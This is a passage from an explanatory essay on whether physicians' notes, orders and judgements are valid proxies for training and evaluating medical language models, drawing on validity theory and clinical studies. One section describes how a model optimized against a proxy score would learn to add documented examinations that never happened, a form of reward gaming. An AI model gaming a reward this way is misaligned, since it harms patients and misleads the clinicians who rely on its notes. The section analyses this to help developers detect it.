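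If option 1 promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, and option 2 does the reverse, the differences are +2 and −2. With weights of 0.4 on autonomy and 0.1 on nonmaleficence, the right-hand side is 0.6, so the chance of choosing option 1 is about 65%. The researchers fitted the weights that best matched each decision-maker's 50 choices, then converted them into shares that add up to 100%. The conversion magnifies differences, so a weight that exceeds another by 0.3 gets a share about three times as large.

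This is an inverse model, and it makes the normative assumption that the four principles account for any consistent pattern in the choices. A physician who continued the newborn's treatment because she feared a lawsuit would look much like one who continued it out of respect for the parents' wishes.

Autonomy's share was 44% for the 25 physicians pooled together, but ranged from 17% to 81% among individuals. Among the 12 language models tested in January 2026, it ranged from 6% to 31%, and for half of the models it was lower than for any physician.

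The paper's main conclusion is that the overall profiles of nine of the 12 models were no further from the physicians' pooled profile than individual physicians' profiles tend to be. The exceptions were GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, joined by Kimi K2 when the larger panel was used. Under a statistical method that allows for noise in each physician's answers, eight models each had at least an 88% probability of falling outside the physicians' range.

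The profiles of particular models are less reliable. Eight physicians relabelled the options without seeing the original labels, and pairs of them agreed on 59% of labels on average. When the researchers refitted the weights with the new labels, the top priority changed for six of the 12 models, although the three original exceptions remained the furthest from the physicians. Profiles also change between versions. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, gave autonomy twice the share that GPT 5.2 did and fell just inside the physicians' range.

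### One answer for every patient

Each model answered each dilemma ten times, with settings that allow the answer to vary. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times on 82% of the dilemmas. Its answers varied no more on dilemmas that split the physicians than on those that didn't.

Rewording a case changed the models' recommendation less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers asked again without changing anything. When they reversed an ethically important detail, such as which treatment the patient preferred, the rate rose to 23%. Chandak and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the models respond to values. But even then the models kept their original recommendation about three-quarters of the time, which is worrying, even if other considerations sometimes outweighed the change.

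Consistency is usually good in a physician, and the physicians might have been as consistent as the models, since they were given the dilemmas only once. But a single model can give the same judgement to far more patients than a single physician can. Suppose 1,000 patients face a choice on which physicians split 55 to 45. If each sees a different physician, about 550 get one recommendation and 450 the other, and anyone unhappy with the advice can seek a second opinion. If they all consult the same model, all 1,000 are likely to get the same recommendation. The 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did, but that variation does little for patients whose hospital has bought only one model.

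Preference training could produce this kind of consistency from divided opinions. Suppose that 55% of physicians prefer answer A to answer B, and the frozen copy of the model gives both answers equal probability. A model that fits the physicians' comparisons perfectly under direct preference optimization favours A with odds of $(55/45)^{1/\beta}$. It chooses A about 88% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 98% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.05. The audit did not investigate why its models were so consistent, so this is only a possible explanation.

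Having the model choose at random in proportion to physicians' votes would be an odd way to fix the problem, because patients don't want chance to decide whether their treatment continues. Chandak and colleagues consider using several models as a jury but see more promise in models that adjust to each patient's values, though they acknowledge evidence that current models are hard to steer this way. If good care is care that fits the patient's own aims, adjusting to the patient is also the better goal, because the split among physicians may be a poor guide to what a particular patient wants. The models already mention most of the considerations on both sides before making a recommendation, so a patient who reads the whole answer will see some of the disagreement.

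### Trade-offs in judging glucose control

Values also affect judgements that look purely technical. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) asked five commercial language models to judge which patient in each pair of synthetic patients with type 1 diabetes had better control, using summary statistics from continuous glucose monitors. The researchers turned these judgements into a ranking.

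They compared each ranking with two standard measures. Time in range is the share of the day that a patient's glucose spends within target limits. The Glycemia Risk Index also accounts for how far glucose strays from those limits and in which direction, using weights that reflect clinicians' preferences. Suppose two patients each spend 70% of the day in range. One has slightly high glucose for the rest of the day, while the other's is sometimes low enough to make her shaky while driving. Their time in range is the same, but few clinicians would rate their glucose control equally.

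Newer models agreed with the risk index more closely than older ones. But when the researchers varied the profiles, they found cases where models weighed mild lows and mild highs differently from the index. The overall correlation hid these differences, so a developer who checked only the average agreement could miss a model that underrates the danger of low glucose, an error that matters most for patients who are prone to it.

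### Disagreement and error

When physicians disagree, some of them may be wrong because they misread the case, were careless or believed something false about a treatment. If so, a model that reproduced the full range of their answers for the sake of pluralism would also reproduce their mistakes, which would not help patients.

A researcher cannot tell from votes alone how much of a disagreement is error. Suppose 14 out of 20 physicians choose comfort care for the newborn. All 20 may hold firm convictions, or all 20 may be torn, each with a 70% chance of choosing comfort care on any given day. The researcher could find out by asking them again a month later. Nobody will change sides if their convictions are firm, but about 42% will if they are all torn (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

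The audit asked each physician only once. It found that 10 of the 20 had priorities statistically distinguishable from equal weights, so those 10 were not answering at random. But 20 physicians with identical priorities could also have produced that result. Estimates from 50 choices each are noisy, so the true range of physicians' views on autonomy is probably narrower than 17% to 81%.

Even when physicians' disagreements persist, they may be about facts rather than values. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences or financial incentives did. They then write as if physicians' values drive spending. But a surgeon who operates often because he overestimates the benefit may have the same values as a colleague who rarely operates.

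One way to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values is to ask physicians for their prognosis as well as their decision. If those who choose comfort care for a newborn think the chance of severe disability is 90%, and those who continue treatment think it is 40%, they disagree at least partly about the prognosis, which follow-up of similar children could help to settle. If they give similar estimates and still choose differently, a difference in values becomes more likely. Researchers could also let them discuss the case and see who changes their mind and why, although a junior doctor might give in to a professor without being persuaded.

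The audit's reviewers removed cases that depended mainly on clinical evidence, so a larger share of the remaining disagreement probably concerns values. Beliefs about the drug and lack of time probably explain much more of the disagreement about sinus pain. Before deciding whether a model should preserve a disagreement among physicians, a developer needs to know whether it comes from values or from causes like these. Prescribing an antibiotic for a viral infection is a mistake even if 45% of physicians would do it, but the same share may be right to continue a newborn's treatment when the parents understand the risks and want it. This distinction also matters for disagreements about replies to patients' messages or ratings of a model's answers.

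## What makes a proxy valid

A developer cannot observe good practice or the values physicians would endorse, so she has to argue that her records measure whichever one she is aiming for. Psychologists faced the same problem in the early 1950s, when they had tests for traits such as anxiety but nothing more trustworthy to check them against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how a researcher could still gather evidence for or against such a test.

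"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect one, with both rising together.) This correlation is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweaty palms. If she claims the test measures proneness to anxiety, she has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at bad news about an exam.

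The two explanations lead to different predictions. Anxious students should seem tense to their friends and think less clearly after a painful electric shock, while ambitious students should differ from the rest in their career aims. In the example, the scores correlate with tenseness and muddled thinking but hardly with career aims, so anxiety is the better explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the expected relationships around a concept its "nomological network", and hold that these relationships give the concept its meaning.

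Good practice has such a network too. Justified care should depend on how ill the patient is and what they want, and it should change when the evidence changes. It should depend much less on how soon the clinic closes. A researcher can check each expectation against the records. If one fails, the records may be a poor measure of good practice, but the expectation may also be wrong or the check badly designed.

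Cronbach and Meehl write that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." For example, a file of antibiotic orders is excellent evidence that physicians prescribed antibiotics, but even a file with no errors may not be evidence that the patients needed them.

### Five questions about clinicians' records

Later researchers sorted the evidence into kinds. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, adapted the scheme to computer systems and listed seven kinds of validity, five of which lead to clearly different questions about medical records. (The other two are face validity, which is whether the results look plausible, and hypothesis validity, which overlaps with predictive validity.)

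| Kind of validity | What it requires | A question about clinicians' records |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The measure covers all the relevant parts of the target and nothing else | Do orders for sinus pain reflect the physician's explanation and follow-up, or only her choice of drug? |
| Convergent | It agrees with other sound measures of the same target | Do physicians whose orders look good also impress colleagues who watch them at work? |
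| Discriminant | It does not follow things unrelated to the target | Do orders change with the time of day when patients are equally ill? |
| Predictive | It forecasts related facts that did not go into it | Do patients whose care looks good on paper have fewer complications? |
| Consequential | Using it has acceptable results | If a model learns from these orders, whose care improves and whose gets worse? |

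A measure can leave out part of what it is meant to capture (construct underrepresentation) or pick up something unrelated (construct-irrelevant variance). Messick, who describes both faults in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), illustrates the second with a test of subject knowledge whose difficult reading passages give poor readers low marks even if they know the subject. A clinical record can have both faults. For example, a physician's note might omit her reason for prescribing an antibiotic and include a chest examination she never did.

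A developer also has to define good care before she can check whether her records cover it. Cronbach and Meehl describe two researchers, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks and another who includes hidden hostility. The same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. "Good care" is at least as ambiguous. A developer who judges care by outcomes could be satisfied that her data are valid and still fail to persuade someone who judges care by how well it fits the patient's aims. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to say which meaning they are measuring, though they don't require everyone to agree on one.

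Convergent evidence is the easiest kind to overrate, because two measures can agree when they share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It uses arrests as a proxy for crimes. Its scores would probably match those of other tools that count arrests, but that agreement would provide no information about crimes that led to no arrest. Likewise, if physicians write notes partly to justify what they bill, agreement between notes and bills is weak evidence that either describes the care accurately.

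Some specialists object that consequences don't belong in a definition of validity, since an accurate measure can have unwelcome effects. Messick answers that harm counts against a measure's validity only when a flaw in the measure causes it. The measure is at fault if a clinic loses patients because it was marked down for its doctors' short notes, but not if it loses them because the measure accurately showed that it gives poor care.

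### Validity and reliability

A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that random errors reduce reliability, while systematic errors reduce validity. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whose school district scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. He got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Scores that vary this much cannot be a good guide to how well he teaches.

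High reliability does not prove validity. A physician who prescribes an antibiotic for every sore throat is perfectly consistent but often wrong. The language models that rarely changed their answers to dilemmas that divided physicians were also consistent, but that did not make their answers right. Messick describes construct-irrelevant variance as "excess reliable variance", meaning that a distortion can recur as dependably as the thing one wants to measure.

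Reliability is also much easier to check than validity, because a researcher only has to repeat the measurement. This may be partly why even psychologists, whose field invented the term, neglect validity. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

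### Cost as a substitute for need

The best-known invalid proxy in medicine is the cost of care, which a commercial algorithm predicted for each patient because need is hard to measure. Health systems wanted to give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to the patients with the greatest needs, and they used the algorithm to choose them. Caring for sick people does cost more, and cost looked like an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

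*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. The study used diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs to compare how ill patients with the same score were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

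Unequal access to care explains the gap. Less money is spent on patients who have trouble getting to a doctor, however ill they are. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

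Jacobs and Wallach use the case to show which problems different tests of validity can detect. Cost lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health. It lacks discriminant validity because the scores varied with race in ways that differences in illness could not explain. Its lack of predictive validity is the most instructive failure, because the algorithm was built to predict. Predicting next year's costs from this year's tests the algorithm, but predictive validity requires a check against something outside it, such as the patients' actual health. Cost failed that check because Black and White patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy.

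A better proxy than cost was available. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. By one measure, the new version reduced the bias by 86%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* found that a difference between high-risk Black and White patients disappeared when chronic conditions replaced cost as the predicted outcome.

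The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. Diabetes appears in the count only if a physician has diagnosed it, and people who seldom see a physician have fewer chances to be diagnosed. The count is surely closer to need than cost was, but it may still understate the needs of the same patients.

### A medical benchmark against real notes

Developers also need proxies to judge finished models. They usually use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on which anyone can compare models. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, looked at the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years and found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks made from medical exams. The most popular was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American licensing exam.

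A good score on MedQA is supposed to show that a model has medical knowledge it could use in practice. To test this, researchers took the correct answer to each question, a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten physician notes that included it in the assessment and plan. They then compared each model's accuracy on the exam questions with its accuracy on the matching real cases.

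All seven models in Alaa and colleagues' results scored lower on real cases than on the exam. GPT-4 fell from 71% to 28%, while Llama 3 got only 54% on the exam but had the highest score on real cases, at 48%. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two scores modest, but the figures they list give a correlation of about −0.06, so a model's exam score did not predict its rank on real cases.

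The paper also reports how often each model was right on real cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. For a perfect benchmark this would be close to 100%, but it ranged from 29% for GPT-4 to 56% for Llama 3. For three of the seven models, the figure was 12 to 14 percentage points higher than their overall accuracy on real cases, so the exam questions did carry some information about which real cases those models would get right. The paper describes the figures as little better than overall accuracy, which may be slightly too harsh on MedQA.

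Differences in content between MedQA and real notes may partly explain the poor results. MedQA devotes a larger share of its content to diagnosis and a smaller share to treatment than real notes do. Its cases also mention far fewer medical concepts, because the exam's writers remove whatever the candidate doesn't need, while real notes are full of irrelevant detail. Real notes also come without a list of possible answers, and the models did worse on MedQA as the number of options grew.

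The experiment was a demonstration, and its numbers should be treated with caution. A correlation based on seven models is very imprecise, so the true relationship could be strongly positive. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, which lowered its score but may have little to do with its medical knowledge. All the records came from one centre, the models are several generations old, and the paper acknowledges that two cases with the same answer may not be clinically similar. Still, these weaknesses are not evidence that a high exam score means competence with patients. Newer tests such as HealthBench, which scores written answers against physicians' criteria, need the same kind of check.

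A deeper problem is that the answer key for the real cases was what the physician had written. If the physician had prescribed an antibiotic out of habit, a model that recommended waiting would have been marked wrong. The experiment therefore checked one proxy against another. Cronbach and Meehl warned that a test might be as good a measure as the ratings used to validate it. In their example, a psychiatrist's ratings are used to validate a test of rigidity, and he explains that he rated an easy-going patient as rigid because the man had leaned over to straighten a desk blotter.

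### Why more data does not remove a shared distortion

A small model shows how much harm a distorted record can do. Suppose a developer compares clinics by scoring how good the care looks in their records. Each record's score, $P$, has three parts:

$$P = V + W + e$$

$V$ is the true quality of the clinic's care. $W$ is a distortion that affects everyone at the clinic because they work under the same pressures. For example, doctors in a hurry may rely on templates that list examinations they didn't do, which makes their care look more thorough than it was. The last part, $e$, is random error that differs from record to record, such as a slip of the mouse. The three are independent, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. (Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread.)

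The variance of $P$ is the sum of these, which is 2. The correlation between $P$ and $V$ is the square root of $V$'s share of that variance, so it is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71.

If the developer averages $n$ records from each clinic, the random errors partly cancel, and their variance falls to $0.5/n$. The distortion is the same in every record from the clinic, so averaging leaves it untouched. The correlation with true quality becomes:

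$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.5 + 0.5/n}}$$

| Records per clinic | Correlation between two separate batches (reliability) | Correlation with true quality (validity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.82 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.82 |

With 100 records per clinic, the measure is almost perfectly reliable and its validity has stopped improving. A developer who looked only at the middle column would wrongly think the measure needed no more work.

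Assuming that $V$ and $W$ are independent probably sets the ceiling too high. If pressure makes care worse while making the notes look fuller, the two are negatively correlated, and a correlation of −0.4 lowers the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.74.

Correlation can also miss a distortion completely. If every clinic were under the same pressure, $W$ would be the same everywhere and would not affect the ranking of clinics. With enough records, the correlation with quality would reach 1. But every record would overstate the care, and a model that imitated the records would learn to do the same.

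A second measure with different faults does help. Suppose trained observers sit in on consultations, and their scores also contain a distortion with a variance of 0.5, but one unrelated to templates, such as a tendency to overrate confident doctors. If there are enough scores of each kind to remove random error, averaging the observers' scores with the record scores gives a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, which is higher than any number of records alone could achieve.

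Adding more facts to each record may not help either. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that if a proxy differs from the truth only by independent random noise, extra information generally improves a model's predictions of the truth. If the error is systematic, extra information can make those predictions worse. They describe two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again, but he probably committed fewer crimes for the same record, so he is less likely to reoffend if the neighbourhood itself has little effect on crime. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

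The same could happen with the antibiotic on Friday evening. Suppose physicians prescribe it more often to patients who come then, even though these patients are no sicker than others with the same recorded symptoms. A model given the time of the visit will predict orders more accurately but will be worse at predicting who needs the antibiotic. A developer who leaves the time out is assuming that Friday's patients are no sicker, which the orders cannot confirm. The assumption would be wrong if, for example, people who come on Friday evening have waited until they can no longer stand the pain.

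### What happens when training optimizes the proxy

In the same model, suppose a developer averages many records per clinic and trains only on the clinics that score three points above the mean. If true quality and distortion follow bell curves, these clinics are on average two points above the mean in quality and one point above it in distortion. Two-thirds of their apparent advantage is real, so selecting them is better than choosing clinics at random. But the language model also learns from notes with more distortion than average.

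Direct optimization can do worse, because it doesn't have to preserve the pattern found in the clinics. A reward model that has learned to predict $P$ gives the same credit for a point of $W$ as for a point of $V$, so the language model will tend to gain whichever is easier to get. It is easier to add a line listing a normal chest examination than to judge whether this patient needs one.

Some changes raise the distortion and lower the quality of care. Suppose a change adds one point to $W$ and takes half a point from $V$. The score rises by half a point, so training reinforces the change. After ten such changes, the score is five points higher and the care is five points worse. The original correlation of 0.82 could still have been accurate, because it described records that clinicians wrote before anyone was training a model to raise the score.

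Cronbach and Meehl discuss an early version of this problem, the coaching of pupils for mental tests. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as his score, the test still measures intellectual ability, but if only the score improves, the test is a poor measure of it. A developer can similarly check whether training also improves something that played no part in it, such as how well patients understand the model's advice. This second measure must not share the distortion in the training score, or it will rise along with that score.

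### Imperfect measures and their uses

Every measure is imperfect. Blood pressure readings vary with the patient's anxiety and the size of the cuff, but physicians still use them to guide treatment. If developers had to wait for a flawless measure of good care, they would never train a medical model, and patients would still be treated by tired, imperfect physicians.

Imperfect measures can also lead to better ones. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first trusted because its readings roughly matched what felt hot. It then proved more consistent than touch and fitted better with the rest of physics, so people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree. Physicians' judgements could similarly be a starting point for measures that eventually correct them.

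Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and Messick places it in the interpretation and use of scores, not in the test itself. A developer therefore has to judge whether a proxy is good enough for a stated purpose, given what happens when it is wrong. Signed notes are a reasonable guide to how physicians like a note laid out. If half the physicians put the medication list in an odd place out of habit, a model that does the same causes little harm. But the same notes are a poor guide to whether a man with sinus pain needs an antibiotic, because physicians' habits and haste affect the decision the model has to make.

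It is hard to train a model on the layout of signed notes without also training it on their clinical content, because supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the whole note, including the plan. A developer who wants only the layout would have to exclude the clinical content from the training signal, for example by rewarding only the order of the headings. If she later wants the model to suggest treatments, she will have to validate the notes again, because evidence that they were good enough for formatting does little to show that they are good enough for this.

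## Clinical notes as a proxy

A signed note could be a proxy for what a physician did, what she thought or what she valued. Supervised fine-tuning uses it as all three, since the model learns to reproduce the whole text. Her actions are the easiest of the three to check, because an observer can watch the visit.

### Documented and observed examinations

In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) compared residents' signed notes with what happened in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals. Twelve observers shadowed the residents, who are licensed doctors still training in a specialty. The residents believed the study was about how they used their time. When the researchers revealed its real purpose, three of the 12 residents withdrew over privacy concerns, which left nine residents and 180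 encounters.

The researchers checked two parts of each note. The review of systems lists the symptoms a patient reported or denied, grouped by body system. Using audio recordings, the researchers confirmed 755 (38.5%) of the 1,961 body systems documented there. The physical examination lists what the doctor looked at, felt or listened to. Observers confirmed 760 (53.2%) of the 1,429 body systems for which the note implied a visible action, such as using a stethoscope.

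Much of the gap in symptoms comes from a stock statement that all other systems were negative. Residents wrote it in 97 of 177 notes, and the researchers counted it as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without those statements, the confirmed share rises to only 54.2%.

Some of the unconfirmed examinations may have taken place. Ten of the observers were undergraduates, and although they had trained and passed a test, they could have missed a doctor glancing at a rash. The observers followed the residents, but the senior doctor could also edit the note, so some unconfirmed findings may come from an examination that no observer saw. The study may also have underestimated how often notes record examinations that didn't happen, because doctors who know someone is watching probably examine patients more thoroughly than usual, and the three who withdrew may have kept less accurate notes than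 those who stayed. All nine residents belonged to one training programme, so the percentages may not hold for experienced physicians or other specialties.

The mismatches varied with the patient's reason for coming. This table gives the share of documented examinations that observers could not confirm for each reason.

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitals |
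|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal or genital problem | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

When residents documented an examination of the body part that was troubling the patient, they had nearly always done it. Most of the examinations they documented but didn't do were of the ears, nose and throat in patients with chest or stomach trouble. The counts are small, and nobody had validated this kind of analysis before, but the pattern is strong. A note seems to be decent evidence about the examination that mattered most, but poor evidence about the others.

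A model trained on these notes would learn to report a normal throat in a patient with stomach pain, whether or not anyone had examined it. That line becomes harmful if the patient comes back with a fever and another doctor relies on it.

Each resident's accuracy was similar at the two hospitals, even though only one supplied human scribes. Personal habit or shared training may therefore explain the residents' accuracy better than the pressures of one workplace, but nine people are too few to be sure.

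### Billing rules and copied text

American doctors have had a financial reason to document examinations of little medical use. Berdahl and colleagues trace this incentive to 1995, when the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, tied payment to documentation. Under those rules, a complete review of systems had to include at least ten systems, but one sentence could cover all the systems with nothing to report. So the residents' stock sentence was acceptable for billing, provided that they had asked the questions. In 2017 the agency acknowledged that its guidelines might be outdated, and in 2021 it relaxed them for office visits.

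A change of this kind is useful to a developer. If the lists of normal findings shrink after the rules change, while the patients and their treatment stay the same, doctors were probably writing the extra lines for the insurer. A model trained on the older notes would keep writing them.

Doctors write little of the text in clinical notes from scratch. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017), in *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes*, traced the origin of the text in 23,630 hospital notes by 460 clinicians. The clinicians had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% from elsewhere and imported the other 36%, which included material such as lists of laboratory results.

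Copying text from earlier notes is often sensible, because facts such as a penicillin allergy don't change from day to day. But supervised fine-tuning treats each copy as another example. Suppose a doctor writes on Monday that a patient has pneumonia and copies the sentence into each daily note through Friday. On Wednesday she decides the patient has heart failure instead and starts including that too, without deleting the old sentence. The model is then trained on five examples of the diagnosis she abandoned and only three of her current one.

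### Care that never reaches the chart

Doctors also do things they don't write down. To measure this, researchers use standardized patients, actors trained to present the same illness to every doctor and to fill in a checklist afterwards. In *Comparison of Vignettes, Standardized Patients, and Chart Abstraction* (2000), Peabody, Luck and colleagues sent such actors to primary care doctors and scored each visit from both the actor's checklist and the chart. The doctors scored about 76% on the checklists and about 66% on the charts.

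This looks like the opposite of what happened in the emergency departments, but both can be true. A template fills in a normal ear examination without being asked, but no template supplies the four minutes a physician spends explaining why a man with sinus pain should wait a few days. She may record that conversation as "supportive care" or not at all. (Actors' memories are fallible too, and a friendly doctor may get credit for a question she never asked.)

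Clinical notes overstate the routine examination and understate advice and explanation, which are a large part of good care for a condition that usually clears up without treatment. A developer therefore cannot correct the notes by discounting everything in them equally. A model trained only on notes would see many examples of routine examination but few of advice and explanation.

### Signs of fatigue in the text

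A physician's thinking is harder to check. Some notes do set out her reasoning, mostly in the story of the illness and the explanation of her decisions, which doctors are more likely to type or dictate from scratch. The wording may also give some evidence of how attentive she was able to be.

Hsu, Obermeyer and Tan (2023), in *Clinical Notes Reveal Physician Fatigue*, looked for signs of fatigue in notes from 129,228 emergency visits to one academic medical centre between 2010 and 2012. They trained a simple statistical model to distinguish notes by doctors who had worked at least five of the past seven days from notes by doctors on their first shift in a week. The model used each note's length and readability, the share of words of various types, and how easily a small language model could predict each word from the words before it. The two groups of doctors saw similar patients with similar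 complaints, so differences in the text probably came from the doctors.

The overworked doctors wrote more predictable notes. They used "I" and words such as "think" and "believe" less often, and words expressing certainty more often. Hsu and colleagues suggest that a tired doctor may see the patient in a generic way, which would explain why the doctor's words are so easy to predict from text about other patients.

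The signal is weak, though. Given one note of each kind, the model picks out the overworked doctor's note 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a developer starts with equal numbers of both and discards the half that scores highest for tiredness, about 43% of the remaining notes will still come from overworked doctors, assuming the scores for each kind follow a bell curve.

That calculation may understate how well the method works, because days worked are only a proxy for fatigue. A doctor can sleep badly before her first shift in a week, and her notes may then show signs of fatigue even though she is labeled as rested. Hsu and colleagues argue that some of the model's apparent mistakes are closer to the truth than the label. The model's scores were higher on night shifts, after a week of irregular starting times, and after a doctor had already seen many patients that day, none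 of which it had used in training. They would expect this pattern if the model had learned something general about fatigue.

Predicted fatigue was also associated with worse decisions. Emergency doctors who suspect a heart attack can order invasive, expensive tests, and the yield is the share of those tests that find one. Each standard deviation increase in predicted fatigue was associated with an 18% lower yield. If 20 in every 100 tests found a heart attack at one level of fatigue, about 16 would at a level one standard deviation higher. The number of days worked did not predict yield. The link between predicted fatigue and yield is the most interesting result in the paper but also one of the least certain, since it rests on 1,017 tested patients and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

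Fatigue scores were also 12% higher for notes about Black patients than for notes about White patients, and 21% higher for notes about Hispanic patients, although doctors had worked just as many days before seeing them. There is no obvious reason for doctors to be more tired with these patients. The score therefore probably reflects something else as well, such as less attention to the person or more generic writing about them, and either would be bad for a language model to learn.

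Hsu and colleagues also gave a language model the first sentence of real notes and had it write the rest of the patient's history. Its text scored 74% higher on predicted fatigue than the doctors' own. (The preprint's abstract puts the difference at 17%, but the University of Chicago's *Can a Doctor’s Notes Reveal When They’re Tired?*, an account of the version published in *Nature Communications*, also gives 74%.)

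This doesn't establish that the model wrote worse notes. Language models are built to produce probable words, and predictable wording raises the score. A model given one sentence also has to invent the rest, so it will naturally describe a typical patient, whereas an ambient scribe can draw on the whole conversation. The result is still a reason to test whether scribes omit or play down what is unusual about a patient, which may be what justified the treatment.

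### Learning a treatment reward from discharge summaries

Physicians seldom write down what they value. But in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) try to extract something close to it from discharge summaries, which doctors write after a hospital stay, by treating each summary as an implicit judgement of how the stay went.

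Their subject is sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, and they have to keep adjusting both. The method produces a system that recommends doses, not one that writes text, but it uses the same kind of preference training. It has four steps:

1. The researchers took 25,370 intensive care stays from a Boston hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour periods. For each period they had 48 facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and urine output, and the doses given, sorted into five levels of fluids and five of vasopressors.
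2. A language model read each discharge summary and scored the stay from 1 to 5. A 1 means an abrupt death that doctors might have been able to prevent, a 2 a prolonged or unavoidable death, a 3 survival in very poor condition, a 4 partial recovery and a 5 good recovery. The model also rated, from 0 to 1, how informative the summary was about the treatment of sepsis.
3. The researchers paired higher-scoring stays with lower-scoring ones and trained a reward model on the pairs. It gives every four-hour period a reward based on the patient's condition and the doses, and training pushes the better stay towards the higher total.
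4. They trained a policy, which is a rule for choosing doses, to collect as much of this reward as possible. It learned only from the recorded stays and never treated anyone.

For a pair in which stay $i$ has the higher score, the third step makes this quantity small:

$$w_{ij}\,\log\left(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_i-R_j)}\right)$$

$R_i$ and $R_j$ are the total rewards of the two stays. If $w_{ij}$ were 1 and $m_{ij}$ were 0, this would be ordinary preference training. The margin $m_{ij}$ demands a bigger difference in reward when the scores are further apart. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the difference in scores multiplied by both ratings of informativeness. If a 5 and a 2 have ratings of 0.9 and 0.8, the pair's weight is 3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 2.16, three times that of a 4 and a 3 with the same ratings. (A further term keeps the rewards from growing too large.)

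Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries. Their scores exactly matched the language model's 72% of the time and one another's 74% of the time, so the model scored the summaries about as well as another clinician would.

To evaluate the policy, Tan and colleagues measured how far doctors' actual doses were from the ones it would have chosen, then compared that distance with patients' outcomes. With each standard deviation of extra distance, patients had 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. For a policy rewarded only for survival, the figure was 0.62. Distance from either policy was about equally related to deaths. The pattern held among 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, though the difference between the policies was smaller there (0.59 against 0.52).

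The researchers acknowledge that these are associations, and there is reason to discount them because the policy favours fairly light treatment, while doctors give high doses to patients who are deteriorating. Those patients' treatment therefore differs greatly from the policy, and they are likely to do badly whatever dose would have been best. The analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start but not for how they changed afterwards. The outcome also overlaps with the treatment. Vasopressors count as organ support, so a patient who receives them for a day loses that day from the total by definition.

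### Grading decisions after the outcome is known

Whoever writes a discharge summary knows how the stay ended, and the language model that scores the summary has the same information. The scoring instructions cap the score at 2 if the patient dies, however good the decisions were. The training signal therefore has the same flaw as judging a low-risk woman's sensible decision to skip a yearly mammogram by the cancer she later developed.

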